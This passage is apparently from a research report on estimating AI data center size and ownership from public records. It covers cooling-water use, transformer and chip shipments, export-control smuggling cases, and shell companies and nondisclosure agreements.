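where make-up is the water the site takes in. At C = 4, the 100 MW site needs 1.24 million gallons a day. It evaporates three-quarters of that and drains the rest.

Evaporating a million gallons of water a day removes about 107 MW of heat. Estimating a site's total heat from evaporation alone usually gives too low a figure, because a cooling tower also sheds some heat by warming the air, especially in cold weather. If evaporation accounts for only 80% of the cooling, the 100 MW site evaporates about 0.75 million gallons a day.

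### Which records hold which figures

Withdrawal is the water a site takes in. Consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. Discharge is the rest, which usually goes to a sewer. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, reports that data centers typically consume 70–90% of what they withdraw, compared with 5–15% for homes. If all the consumption is evaporation from towers, the data center range implies a C of about 3.3 to 10. The heat calculation needs consumption, but many public records give only withdrawal.

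| Record | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility bills | Withdrawal, often by month | Often confidential, and may omit wells and reclaimed water |
| Well permits and water rights | Maximum withdrawal | No evidence of actual pumping |
| Sewer agreements | Maximum discharge | Actual flow appears only in sewer bills or meter readings |
| Company reports | Consumption, sometimes withdrawal and discharge | Annual, and often for the whole company |

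Cooling tower permits may also list the rate at which water circulates. The permit for Google's Omaha site lists 144,480 gallons per minute, or 208 million gallons a day, but nearly all of that water recirculates. Shedding the corresponding 212 MW of heat would evaporate only about 2 million gallons a day, or 1% of the flow.

### Google in The Dalles

The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people in Oregon, supplies water to several Google data centers. In September 2021 Mike Rogoway, a reporter for *The Oregonian*, asked the city how much water they used. The city refused, calling the figures trade secrets. The county's district attorney ordered the city to release the figures, and the city responded by suing Rogoway and the newspaper, according to *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

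Google paid more than $100,000 toward the city's legal costs (Rogoway, 2022, *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*). The city settled in December 2022, released annual figures for 2012 to 2021, and agreed to provide later figures on request.

According to the records, Google used 355 million gallons in 2021, 29% of the city's total. Google's *Data Center Water Profile* (2023) reports that the company consumed almost 275 million gallons there that year. The difference of about 80 million gallons is the discharge, so C was about 4.4, close to the textbook case above. Evaporating 275 million gallons in a year removes an average of 81 MW of heat.

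News reports often describe the larger figure as consumption; *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022) is one example. An analyst who used that figure in the heat calculation would get 104 MW, which is almost 30% too high.

The table extends the calculation to other years, assuming Google always consumed 77% of the water it received, as in 2021. The 2024 figure follows from OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026), which reports nearly 550 million gallons in 2025, up 26% from 2024.

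| Year | Water supplied to Google | Average heat shed by evaporation |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 233 million gallons | 53 MW |
| 2020 | 280 million gallons | 64 MW |
| 2021 | 355 million gallons | 81 MW |
| 2024 | about 435 million gallons | 99 MW |
| 2025 | nearly 550 million gallons | 125 MW |

Electricity sales provide a rough check for 2024. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *2024 Oregon Utility Statistics* shows that Northern Wasco County People's Utility District, the local power supplier, sold 1,382 gigawatt-hours to 670 commercial and industrial customers, a combined average load of 157 MW. That total should include Google's use. The district has an exclusive franchise in its territory and meters the high-voltage lines that serve its large customers, according to *Place, People, Power and Responsibility* (Falkenberg, 2026), a presentation by one of its executives.

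The other customers probably use little of this power. At four of Oregon's five other people's utility districts, the average business customer used between 78,000 and 136,000 kilowatt-hours in 2024. At those rates, Northern Wasco's other 669 customers would together draw only 6 to 10 MW. That leaves nearly 150 MW for Google and any large factories, possibly including the area's aluminum extrusion company. Unless factories take a large share, the water estimate of 99 MW is about two-thirds of Google's power use.

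Heat that left as warm air could explain much of the shortfall. The estimate also depends on the assumed 77%, since 70% would give 89 MW and 90% would give 115 MW. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) notes that Google's 2025 environmental report lists withdrawal and consumption for The Dalles and five other American campuses, so an analyst could use the site's own ratio of consumption to withdrawal instead.

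The water figures also need checking. Ehrlich (2026), in *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*, puts Google's use at about 1 million gallons a day, or about 365 million gallons a year, which is lower than 435 million. If that figure is for withdrawal, the heat estimate falls to 83 MW. Even so, the method came within a factor of two at a site where Google was known to cool with water.

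Outsiders can also compare water and power plans before a site opens. *Quenett Creek Substation*, a project summary from the federal Bonneville Power Administration, describes a data center expansion in the same power district with an expected load of 300 MW, but does not name the company. Removing that much heat by evaporation, with the same C as in 2021, would take about 3.6 million gallons of water a day, nearly as much as the whole city used per day in 2024.

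However, Ehrlich reports that the city's 2024 water plan allows for an unnamed "large industrial user" needing about 1 million gallons a day. If that allowance includes the expansion, the new buildings will either draw far less than 300 MW most of the time or shed most of their heat without evaporating water.

New water infrastructure is weaker evidence of cooling load than a planned volume of water. The Dalles wants to more than triple the capacity of its reservoir, but city officials deny that this is for Google. They publicly criticized the reporting by OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, which defended it in Ehrlich (2026), *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*.

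### Changes with the weather

Water use can rise and fall with the weather even when the servers draw steady power. Han and colleagues examined 2019 data from a Phoenix data center with cooling towers and a nearly constant IT load. It consumed about 46% more water per unit of computing energy in the peak month than in an average month. An outsider who ignored the weather might have mistaken this for a similar increase in computing.

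The swings are larger at sites that use dry cooling for most of the year and add evaporation on hot days. One Iowa water utility publishes monthly figures for its largest customers, including a data center of this kind whose highest monthly use was 4.3 times its average. At a large AI data center in Wisconsin, planned average demand is 23,000 gallons a day, but the requested peak is 700,000. With three-quarters of the water evaporating, the average would suggest a heat load of about 2 MW and the peak about 56 MW. Even the peak leaves out most of the site's heat load, because the water cools only the non-AI servers.

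At some of these hybrid sites, the water cools outdoor air before the air enters the building. Evaporation then depends on the airflow and on how hot and dry the air is, so the conversion to server heat no longer works. Even at a site with ordinary cooling towers, comparing the same month in different years is safer, after adjusting for temperature.

Annual water totals are little help in working out when a training run took place. A site that runs at half load all year could use about as much water as one that runs at full load for six months and sits idle for the other six. If a site with hybrid cooling starts operating in October, its water use may hardly change until the following summer.

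### Reserved capacity

Agreements with water utilities can indicate a site's planned size, because they often state the maximum amount of water the site may take per day. Latitude Media reports that the *Roanoke Rambler*, a Virginia news outlet, sued a water authority for records on Google's planned campus in Botetourt County. The authority had agreed to supply up to 2 million gallons a day by January 2028, and the amount could later rise to 8 million.

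Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, called treating such limits as normal use a "peak capacity fallacy." He is right that multiplying the limit by 365 would greatly overstate annual consumption. But the peak is more useful than the average for estimating the site's size, because towers rely most on evaporation in hot weather. At C = 4, a supply of 8 million gallons a day could remove about 640 MW of heat.

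Estimates of power based on water allocations are very uncertain, though. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of IT power with evaporative cooling generally needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, and possibly over 5 million in hot climates. Under the general range, an allocation of 8 million gallons a day could correspond to anywhere from 320 to 1,600 MW. Operators also reserve extra water for heat waves and future growth. One operator told reporters that its data center's request for 1.2 million gallons a day was for fighting fires, although earlier reports had attributed it to cooling.

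A sewer agreement can narrow the estimate. For the first phase of a planned data center, Han and colleagues list daily allocations of 2 million gallons of water and 0.57 million gallons of wastewater. If both figures apply to the same hot day, the site would evaporate the difference, 1.43 million gallons, which would remove about 153 MW of heat.

### Dry cooling and closed loops

Many data centers evaporate far less water than the calculation assumes. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat entirely by evaporation takes 1.47 liters of water. Han and colleagues collected 2024 figures for five very large operators, which together consumed 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy and had an average PUE of 1.11. At that PUE, removing all the heat by evaporation would have taken 1.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, so evaporation can have removed at most about a third of their heat.

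Among the five companies, the share ranged from about 6% to 85%. An analyst who assumed full evaporation at a typical site of the company with the lowest share would underestimate the site's power by a factor of more than 16. High water consumption is good evidence of a large heat load, but low consumption doesn't rule one out, because the site may be dry-cooled.

New AI data centers often pump liquid through sealed pipes to cold plates on the chips. Companies call this a closed loop because the same liquid keeps circulating. The loop can release its heat outdoors through dry or evaporative equipment. Liquid-cooled chips can run with warmer coolant than air-cooled servers, so dry equipment is enough for more of the year.

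Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have said they are moving to closed-loop cooling for AI sites, although Latitude Media found it unclear how common the design is in practice. A site announced as closed-loop can still use a lot of water. Han and colleagues describe an Indiana data center with a closed loop that has reserved 8 million gallons a day because it will use evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

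Local water shortages also push companies toward dry cooling. Google says it chooses air cooling or recycled water where a water source is at high risk. Recycled water may come through a separate meter or from a wastewater utility, so the drinking-water account could show almost no use. Quartz (2026) reports that Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale in Arizona have capped industrial water use and require developers to find supplemental supplies. Such rules make water use a poorer guide to a site's size, though developers may sign new contracts and obtain new permits as they seek other supplies.

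Dry cooling uses more electricity than water cooling. Google says water cooling reduces energy use by roughly 10%, while Han and colleagues cite company claims of 25–35%, especially in summer. A site that leaves little trace in water records may therefore have a larger grid connection.

### Access to the records

The Dalles figures became public through Oregon's records law, and a similar request may fail where the law gives trade secrets more protection. After the settlement, Google said it would stop treating water use at its American sites as a trade secret. It now publishes annual figures for each site, but Latitude Media reports that Meta, Amazon and Microsoft do not. In April 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote to Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon asking about water use at their data centers in the state, according to his office's *Wyden Demands Big Tech Execs Answer Questions About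 Data Centers’ Water Impact* (2026).

Figures for future use are harder to get, partly because of nondisclosure agreements. Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?* reported that The Dalles had released the past totals but still refused to say how much water it had promised Google for the years ahead. Han and colleagues recommend that data centers report their peak water use. An outsider who knew the type of cooling could estimate a site's size better from a measured peak than from the annual total or the reserved capacity.

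## Tracing chips, transformers, turbines and other deliveries

Before a site can draw power or water, trucks have to bring in its transformers, generators, cooling units and servers. Outsiders can sometimes follow a heavy item to the site. Individual chips are much harder to follow, so researchers usually start with the number sold and work out who bought them and where they went.

### Heavy equipment on its way to a site

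A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for cargo. It normally lists the sender, recipient, ports, goods and weight. Data companies combine these receipts with customs declarations, where countries release them, and sell access to the resulting records. An analyst can search the records for a developer, its contractors or a transformer maker, although the named recipient may be a freight agent with no obvious link to the site.

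The United States releases details of cargo that arrives by sea, though importers can ask it to withhold their names. Those records omit goods that arrive by road or air. The gap is large because Mexico supplies roughly a quarter of American imports of AI-related goods, according to BusinessToday's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*, and much of that probably crosses the border by truck. The study described in that article also counts electrical and cooling equipment, but only as national totals. Equipment made in the same country as the data center leaves no customs record.

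Oversize-load permits can help outsiders trace domestic deliveries. Road authorities require them for unusually large or heavy loads, and a big transformer can weigh 100 tons or more. The permit normally lists the load's weight and dimensions, the route and the travel dates. Smaller equipment may travel on ordinary trucks without one. A photograph of a delivery can show the type of equipment, and a legible nameplate also gives the manufacturer, rating and voltages.

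Makers of turbines and transformers report their order books to investors, usually as totals. These reports rarely identify a site, but they indicate how long a new customer will wait.

### Ratings and lead times

A substation's transformers put a limit on the power a site can take from the grid. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, give typical ratings of 50 to 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) for the high-voltage units. One MVA delivers slightly less than 1 MW of useful power, and the ratio between them is the power factor. For N transformers of rating S, with r spares and a power factor f,

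site power = (N − r) × S × f

In one example, a 150 MW campus has two 80 MVA transformers, or three if the operator wants a spare. At a power factor of 0.95, two transformers supply 152 MW. An analyst who saw three and assumed that none was a spare would estimate 228 MW, which is 50% too high. Watching the substation would not reveal whether one was a spare, because all three normally share the load.

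The smaller transformers next to data halls can also indicate a data center's power capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that one Microsoft building has 48 MW of IT power in five halls, each with four 3 MVA transformers. That is 2.4 MW of IT power per transformer, so a delivery of 40 for buildings of the same design would suggest about 96 MW. However, many industries use transformers of this size, so a shipment alone doesn't show that the buyer is building a data center.

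High-voltage transformers are distinctive because manufacturers generally build each one for a particular transmission line. In October 2024, delivery took more than 12 months from the order. With that lead time, a developer that orders a transformer in January is unlikely to have a working substation before the following January, even if it has announced an earlier opening. Developers can shorten the wait by ordering before they have settled their plans, so failing to find an order for a site is weaker evidence of delay than seeing no transformer there.

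The same reasoning applies to gas turbines when manufacturers have sold their output years ahead. A developer that promises on-site power next year must already have a place in the queue or plan to use rented, second-hand or smaller machines. Outsiders get much less warning from server sales. Epoch AI assumes that chips enter service about one quarter after they are sold.

### A chip trail through Vietnam

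All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) shows how investigators can use export records to trace shipments. The group found six shipments of restricted A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, destined for two Chinese companies. One trail ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Etron Vietnam. From there, shipments went to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China in July and October 2024. The trail identifies a recipient, but not the data center where the chips ended up.

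The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says the true volume is almost certainly higher. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. Some of the high-value records listed no weight, freight cost or insurance.

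Missing shipment weights matter because customs codes are too broad to identify AI hardware. Nvidia classifies its servers under code 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that an analyst cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops by the codes alone. Value per kilogram would help, since it is far higher for AI servers, but only if the record gives both value and weight.

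Chips may be used outside the country that imports them. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro, an American server maker, can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month at its plant in Johor, Malaysia. Chips that enter Malaysia may therefore leave again inside finished servers.

### From factories to owners to sites

Researchers can count chips most reliably near the start of the supply chain, because few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a dataset that tracks how much of this output the leading chip designers use. Epoch AI estimates sales of finished chips from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' research, as *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains.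 *AI Chip Owners* then assigns those chips to buyers, using statements from sellers and reports of large purchases.

Koopmanschap and Barten use these estimates to ask how much computing capacity might be hidden.

| Category | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
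| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Located at sites in Epoch AI's database | about 3 million | 15% |

The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which is consistent with a total of about 20 million. The estimates for individual owners are also uncertain. Google's own TPUs account for almost 4 million H100e of its holdings, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

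Far more compute has an unknown location than an unknown owner. About 17 million H100e are not at any site in the database, and at least 12.7 million of those belong to a named company. Most are probably in data centers too small or too ordinary for Epoch AI to have cataloged, since it looks for the largest sites.

Customs data are little help in tracing servers from an assembler to a data center. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States, but once a server is in the country, moving it creates no further customs record. The trucks would look like any other freight from the road, and there would be few of them. A building with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 49,000 B200s, or 680 racks of 72. At ten racks to a truck, that is fewer than 70 deliveries.

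Chips are also sold before they are used. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The assembler then has to build and ship the server, and installation can take weeks or months more. Some of the 20.2 million may be in warehouses, and the total excludes stock that Nvidia has not sold. The total also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

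### What the remainder implies about hidden sites

The 4.5 million H100e without a named owner are not all hidden. The Chinese share is mostly legal imports and domestic chips, such as Huawei's, that Epoch AI assigns to Chinese companies as a group. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

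A cluster that size would match OpenAI's Abilene site and, with similar chips, would need about 800 MW of IT power. One owner would have to gather nearly all the unaccounted-for chips in one place to build it, so the largest hidden cluster is probably much smaller.

But the one million figure is a judgment about how much more researchers could trace. A company whose purchases are fully accounted for could also hide some of its chips in an undeclared site. Accounting errors can be as large as the supposed remainder. Epoch AI announced on April 15, 2026 that an error in its treatment of Oracle's chips had inflated the "Other" category by around 1 million H100e.

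The table's figure for China, 1.12 million H100e, probably excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) says nearly 300,000 H100e of allegedly diverted or missing chips equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies China bought or made about 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e, which is in line with the table. Smuggled chips may be counted in other owners' totals, because they were sold to someone before they reached China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, which would raise China's total to about 1.8 million.

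The company that owns a chip also may not be the one using it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their computing capacity by renting chips in other countries, so a count of chips inside China would miss that share.

### How smuggling came to light

Two cases make up about 90% of the diverted or missing computing capacity in Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over $2.5 billion of servers that Supermicro had sold to an unnamed company. Prosecutors say more than $500 million worth went to China between April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that the conspirators showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis. Surveillance footage reportedly shows workers loosening the labels on the real servers with hair dryers and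 sticking them on the replicas.

Prosecutors also allege in the indictment that the company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought. An outsider could in principle have looked for this mismatch by comparing the servers' power needs with the cooling capacity at the company's known sites. Epoch AI estimates that the company bought about 80,000 GPUs, half of them B200s. If the rest drew as much power as H100s, the whole order would need roughly 140 MW of IT power. Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations, and Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China.

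In the other large case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing GPUs, roughly 50,000, might have gone to China, been in storage, or been at a site that Nvidia did not visit.

Government records and inspections drove the investigation. According to BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 after the department's monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and its agents and Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed that June. The government announced no charges when it announced a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2026, The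 Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reported that prosecutors were seeking more information from Nvidia, which they regard as a witness.

Smaller cases show how resellers hide where chips end up. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes front companies that bought chips legally in the United States, paperwork that named a buyer who never took delivery, and brokers in Southeast Asia who redirected the goods. The oldest of the four cases, unsealed in November 2025, involved a supposed real estate company in Tampa, Florida. Taiwan's Coast Guard seized 56 servers in May 2026. Prosecutors there say the same network had already smuggled 74 others, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*.

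Public shipment records have uncovered far less. The $13.4 million that C4ADS traced is about 0.5% of the sales in the Supermicro case. National trade totals may reveal more, but they don't show who was involved. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could legitimate differences in recording. China may record a server under the country where it was made, while Malaysia may record it under its first stop, such as Hong Kong.

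*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments look for imports far beyond what a region's declared sites could use. It suggests adapting Blue Lantern, an American program that checks arms exports before and after shipment. The replica servers show that inspectors would have to confirm that the machines work and match their serial numbers. Customs data would miss chips made domestically.

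Nobody knows how much smuggling remains undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing capacity has been detected, which is the main reason its estimate of the total ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Even a high total could be spread across many small sites. One Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s need less than half a megawatt of IT power.

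American officials may soon have better records of chip deliveries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them every month, according to ChinaTalk. Those reports go to the government, so outside researchers would benefit only if officials published them or used them in court.

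## Shell companies, code names and nondisclosure agreements

Deeds and permits usually name the company behind a data center, but the name may be unfamiliar because developers often buy land through a new limited-liability company (LLC). They also often refer to the project by a code name and ask officials and utilities to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which bar the signers from revealing what they learn in the negotiations. These steps hide a project from neighbors and rivals, but hiding it from a government is harder because officials who sign NDAs generally know which company is involved.

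### How a project stays anonymous

Developers often secure land before the public hears of the project. According to Quartz (2026), they use land options, which reserve the right to buy a parcel later, and intermediaries who negotiate for unnamed buyers. Delaware and Nevada let people form an LLC without disclosing its owners, so a search that starts from a deed may end at a name such as Willowbend Capital, a Delaware company that Quartz cites as an example from Arkansas.

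Even landowners may not know who wants to buy their land or what the buyer plans to build. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes a farm owner in Mason County, Kentucky, who refused to sign an NDA that did not name the buyer. Five months later, local officials said a developer was considering the county for a data center. According to *Senators probe whether AI data centers are driving up electricity costs* (Jacobs), three senators have alleged that some land contracts described the buyer only as a "Fortune 100 company" planning an "industrial development".

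Type Investigations (2026) reports that NDAs in Louisiana barred officials from revealing the company's name or details of the project. A state representative from the parish where Amazon plans to build said he knew nothing about the project until the announcement, although other legislators from the area had signed NDAs. In Minnesota, early planning documents called one proposal "Project Bigfoot". A legislator recalled in Route Fifty (2025) that an employee of the company behind it attended public meetings as "Ken Confidential".

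Even an NDA may omit the company's name. An official in Wharton County, Texas, signed one with VisionFirst Advisors, a contractor linked to an Amazon project, according to Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026).

Anyone who learns what a code name stands for can search old agendas, minutes and emails for that name. Project Jupiter, a site in New Mexico, still goes by its code name, although KANW's *US Rep. Vasquez backs 2 federal data center bills* (2026) and other reports identify it as an Oracle and OpenAI data center.

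A site's owner and user usually become known last, after permits or satellite images have shown its location, number of buildings and approximate power capacity. For example, a reporter could already locate Meta's site and list the power plants when Meta was still an unnamed customer in Entergy's redacted filings.

Early in a project, however, NDAs can hide its size too. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, says officials in Shreveport, Louisiana, spent months concealing details of an Amazon project, including a proposal to sell the company up to 5 million gallons of water a day. Cooling towers that evaporate three-quarters of their supply could remove about 400 MW of heat with that much water. If the figure had been public, an outsider could have roughly estimated the site's cooling load.

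### Reasons and objections

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Spotlight PA (2026) that land prices can change once people know a company is looking at a site. Technology executives say contractors raise their quotes when they learn the client is a large AI company, according to World Journal's *WSJ獨家：民主黨眾議員要求科技大廠說明數據中心保密協議*, a Chinese-language summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The executives also want to keep proprietary details from competitors. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) adds that secrecy can help developers get better subsidies and make locations compete with each other.

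The case for secrecy weakens as a project advances. A developer no longer needs to worry about land prices once it has bought the land, or about contractors' quotes once it has signed the contracts. If secrecy helps a developer negotiate a better subsidy deal, residents have a reason to object, because that deal costs the town more.

Panelists at an industry conference told Saxena (2026) that residents may hear of a project only after officials have negotiated the tax breaks (*Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). Representative Jamie Raskin argues that residents then cannot weigh the costs and benefits or hold officials to account. He has asked Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle for copies of their nondisclosure agreements, and whether anyone used them to refuse public records requests. Such refusals would also affect researchers who rely on those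 records.

Secrecy can cause distrust even if nothing improper happened. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) found this in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, where NDAs covered talks with the developer Applied Digital. Secrecy may not last long either. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, told Saxena that workers at a site "tell the whole town".

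### How common the agreements are

A survey by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities that had an existing, approved or proposed data center, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. The share of projects with NDAs could differ, since a county with dozens of data centers would be included in the 25 even if it had signed only one NDA.

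The news organization Wisconsin Watch found nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in four of seven major data center projects in Wisconsin, WPR reports. Officials in DeForest had no NDA but still worked on a proposed $12 billion data center for months before announcing it.

The mayor of Casper, Wyoming, said he had never signed an NDA with a data center company (Cowboy State Daily, *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements*, 2026). He also knew of no large data center projects in the city, so his statement is weak evidence that such projects go ahead without NDAs.

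### Bans and pledges

Many of the bills to restrict NDAs have stalled. In Minnesota, a proposed ban on NDAs for local officials failed in 2025, and lawmakers tried again in 2026 with bills such as *SF 4548*. Wisconsin's session ended without a data center law, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

The New Jersey Senate passed a bill in October 2026 to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). Leader Publications' *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* reports that a Pennsylvania Senate committee approved a bill against NDAs between data center developers and state or local governments. An executive order of August 18, 2026 had already ended such agreements at Pennsylvania's state agencies, according to Tom's Guide's *States are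 starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*.

Accounts conflict on whether Florida's new law, SB 484, restricts NDAs. FSU College of Law's *Public Records and Data Center Development* says it restricts agencies from signing NDAs that keep information about a potential data center from the public. But Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) says the law does not ban NDAs with state agencies. That fits WUSF's *Florida House weakens transparency requirement in data center bill, sends to Senate* (2026), which reported in March that the House had removed the Senate's ban.

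In Congress, the No Secrets for Data Centers Act would stop government officials from using NDAs to keep project details confidential (WCPO, *New bill targets secrecy around data center projects*). It was still pending in December 2026, when its sponsor planned to fold it into a larger bill in the next Congress (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). The Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act might help outsiders more, but only if state and local governments released the information they received. It would require developers to give those governments information on energy and water use, with fines of up to $20,000 a day.

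Some companies have promised to stop using NDAs. Microsoft made that pledge in March 2026, Amazon in October and OpenAI in November, though OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Amazon's pledge covers public utilities as well as government agencies, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers*. But Amazon is not revisiting its existing agreements, and it says only that it will try to keep other developers' NDAs from limiting what it or a government can disclose. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still subject to two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

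These bans and pledges cover nondisclosure agreements with public officials. A company can still buy land through an LLC, and a data center's owner can still keep its tenants' names private.

### Recovering the name

An LLC that owns land usually leaves public records that may help identify who is behind it. Its state registration lists an agent who accepts legal papers, and property records may give a mailing address for tax bills. The officer, lawyer or engineer who signs its applications may have signed others for a known data center company.

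The value of a match depends on how rare it is. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain company is behind an LLC, then finds that the LLC's law firm works on half of that company's projects but only a tenth of everyone else's. The match is five times as likely if the company is behind the LLC, so it raises the odds from 1:4 to 5:4, or a probability of 56%. A second, independent clue of equal strength would raise the probability to 86%. But the clues may not be independent. If an LLC uses its lawyer's office as its mailing address, for example, a match on both the lawyer and the address counts as one clue. A match on the registered agent is often useless, because commercial agents can serve thousands of unrelated companies.

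Other sources may reveal the company. A tax agreement can identify a tenant, as the development authority's records did for X Corp in Atlanta. A builder may discuss a project in public, as one contractor did with Meta's site in Richland Parish. Job ads for data center technicians in a small town can also reveal the operator, though a company may not post them until shortly before the site opens.

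### Amazon's buildings in Madison County

Some companies reuse building designs, so outsiders can identify the owner without any documents. In Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI treated the buildings' resemblance to Amazon's Indiana data center as confirmation that they were Amazon's.

A news report had already named the company and the county, so the researchers only had to distinguish Amazon's buildings from other large buildings there. Identifying an unknown owner from a building's design alone would require a more distinctive match, and it would be harder with a company that varies its designs. Cleanview notes that Meta has three different data center designs on its Prometheus campus in Ohio.

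Images were more useful in Mississippi because the state had closed off another source of evidence. Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers* reports that the legislature passed three bills for data center companies investing at least $10 billion in a two-day special session in January 2024. Amazon announced a $10 billion investment the next day. One bill exempted Entergy's supply contract with Amazon from review by the state's utility regulator and let Entergy build plants and transmission lines without the usual certificate of need. Outsiders therefore could not count on a regulator's docket like the one that helped reveal Meta's plans in Louisiana.

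### Amazon's gas plant in West Texas

Cleanview connected Amazon to a West Texas power plant by combining public records. The plant, GW Ranch in Pecos County, received a state air permit for 35 gas turbines in January 2026, and its developer, Pacifico Energy, publicized the permit. In early August, Amazon applied to the state for permits to build three data center buildings, with construction to begin immediately.

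According to Cleanview's *Scoop*, the company's researchers made the link by looking for Amazon's project in satellite images and finding freshly cleared land at the site described in the plant's air permit. When they asked Amazon, it confirmed that it had acquired the site and planned to buy power from the plant. Cleanview says the work took only a few hours but relied on data it had spent two and a half years building.

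Amazon had filed the construction permits itself, so Cleanview did not have to identify the company behind a shell. The hard part was showing that the buildings and the plant were part of the same project. Matching them by region would not have been enough, because Microsoft and Chevron were planning another gas-powered campus about 30 miles to the west. The images showed that someone was clearing the right piece of land, and Amazon's answer confirmed who it was. Few inferences of this kind are checked so clearly, and confirmed ones are more likely to make the news than wrong guesses, so this success doesn't show how often the method works.

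The widely reported figure of 7.65 GW for the plant is the turbines' combined maximum rating, while the permit gives a nominal delivered output of 5 GW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, these would support 6.4 GW and 4.2 GW of IT power, respectively. The three buildings in the first permits would use only a small part of either amount unless they were far larger than those at Abilene.

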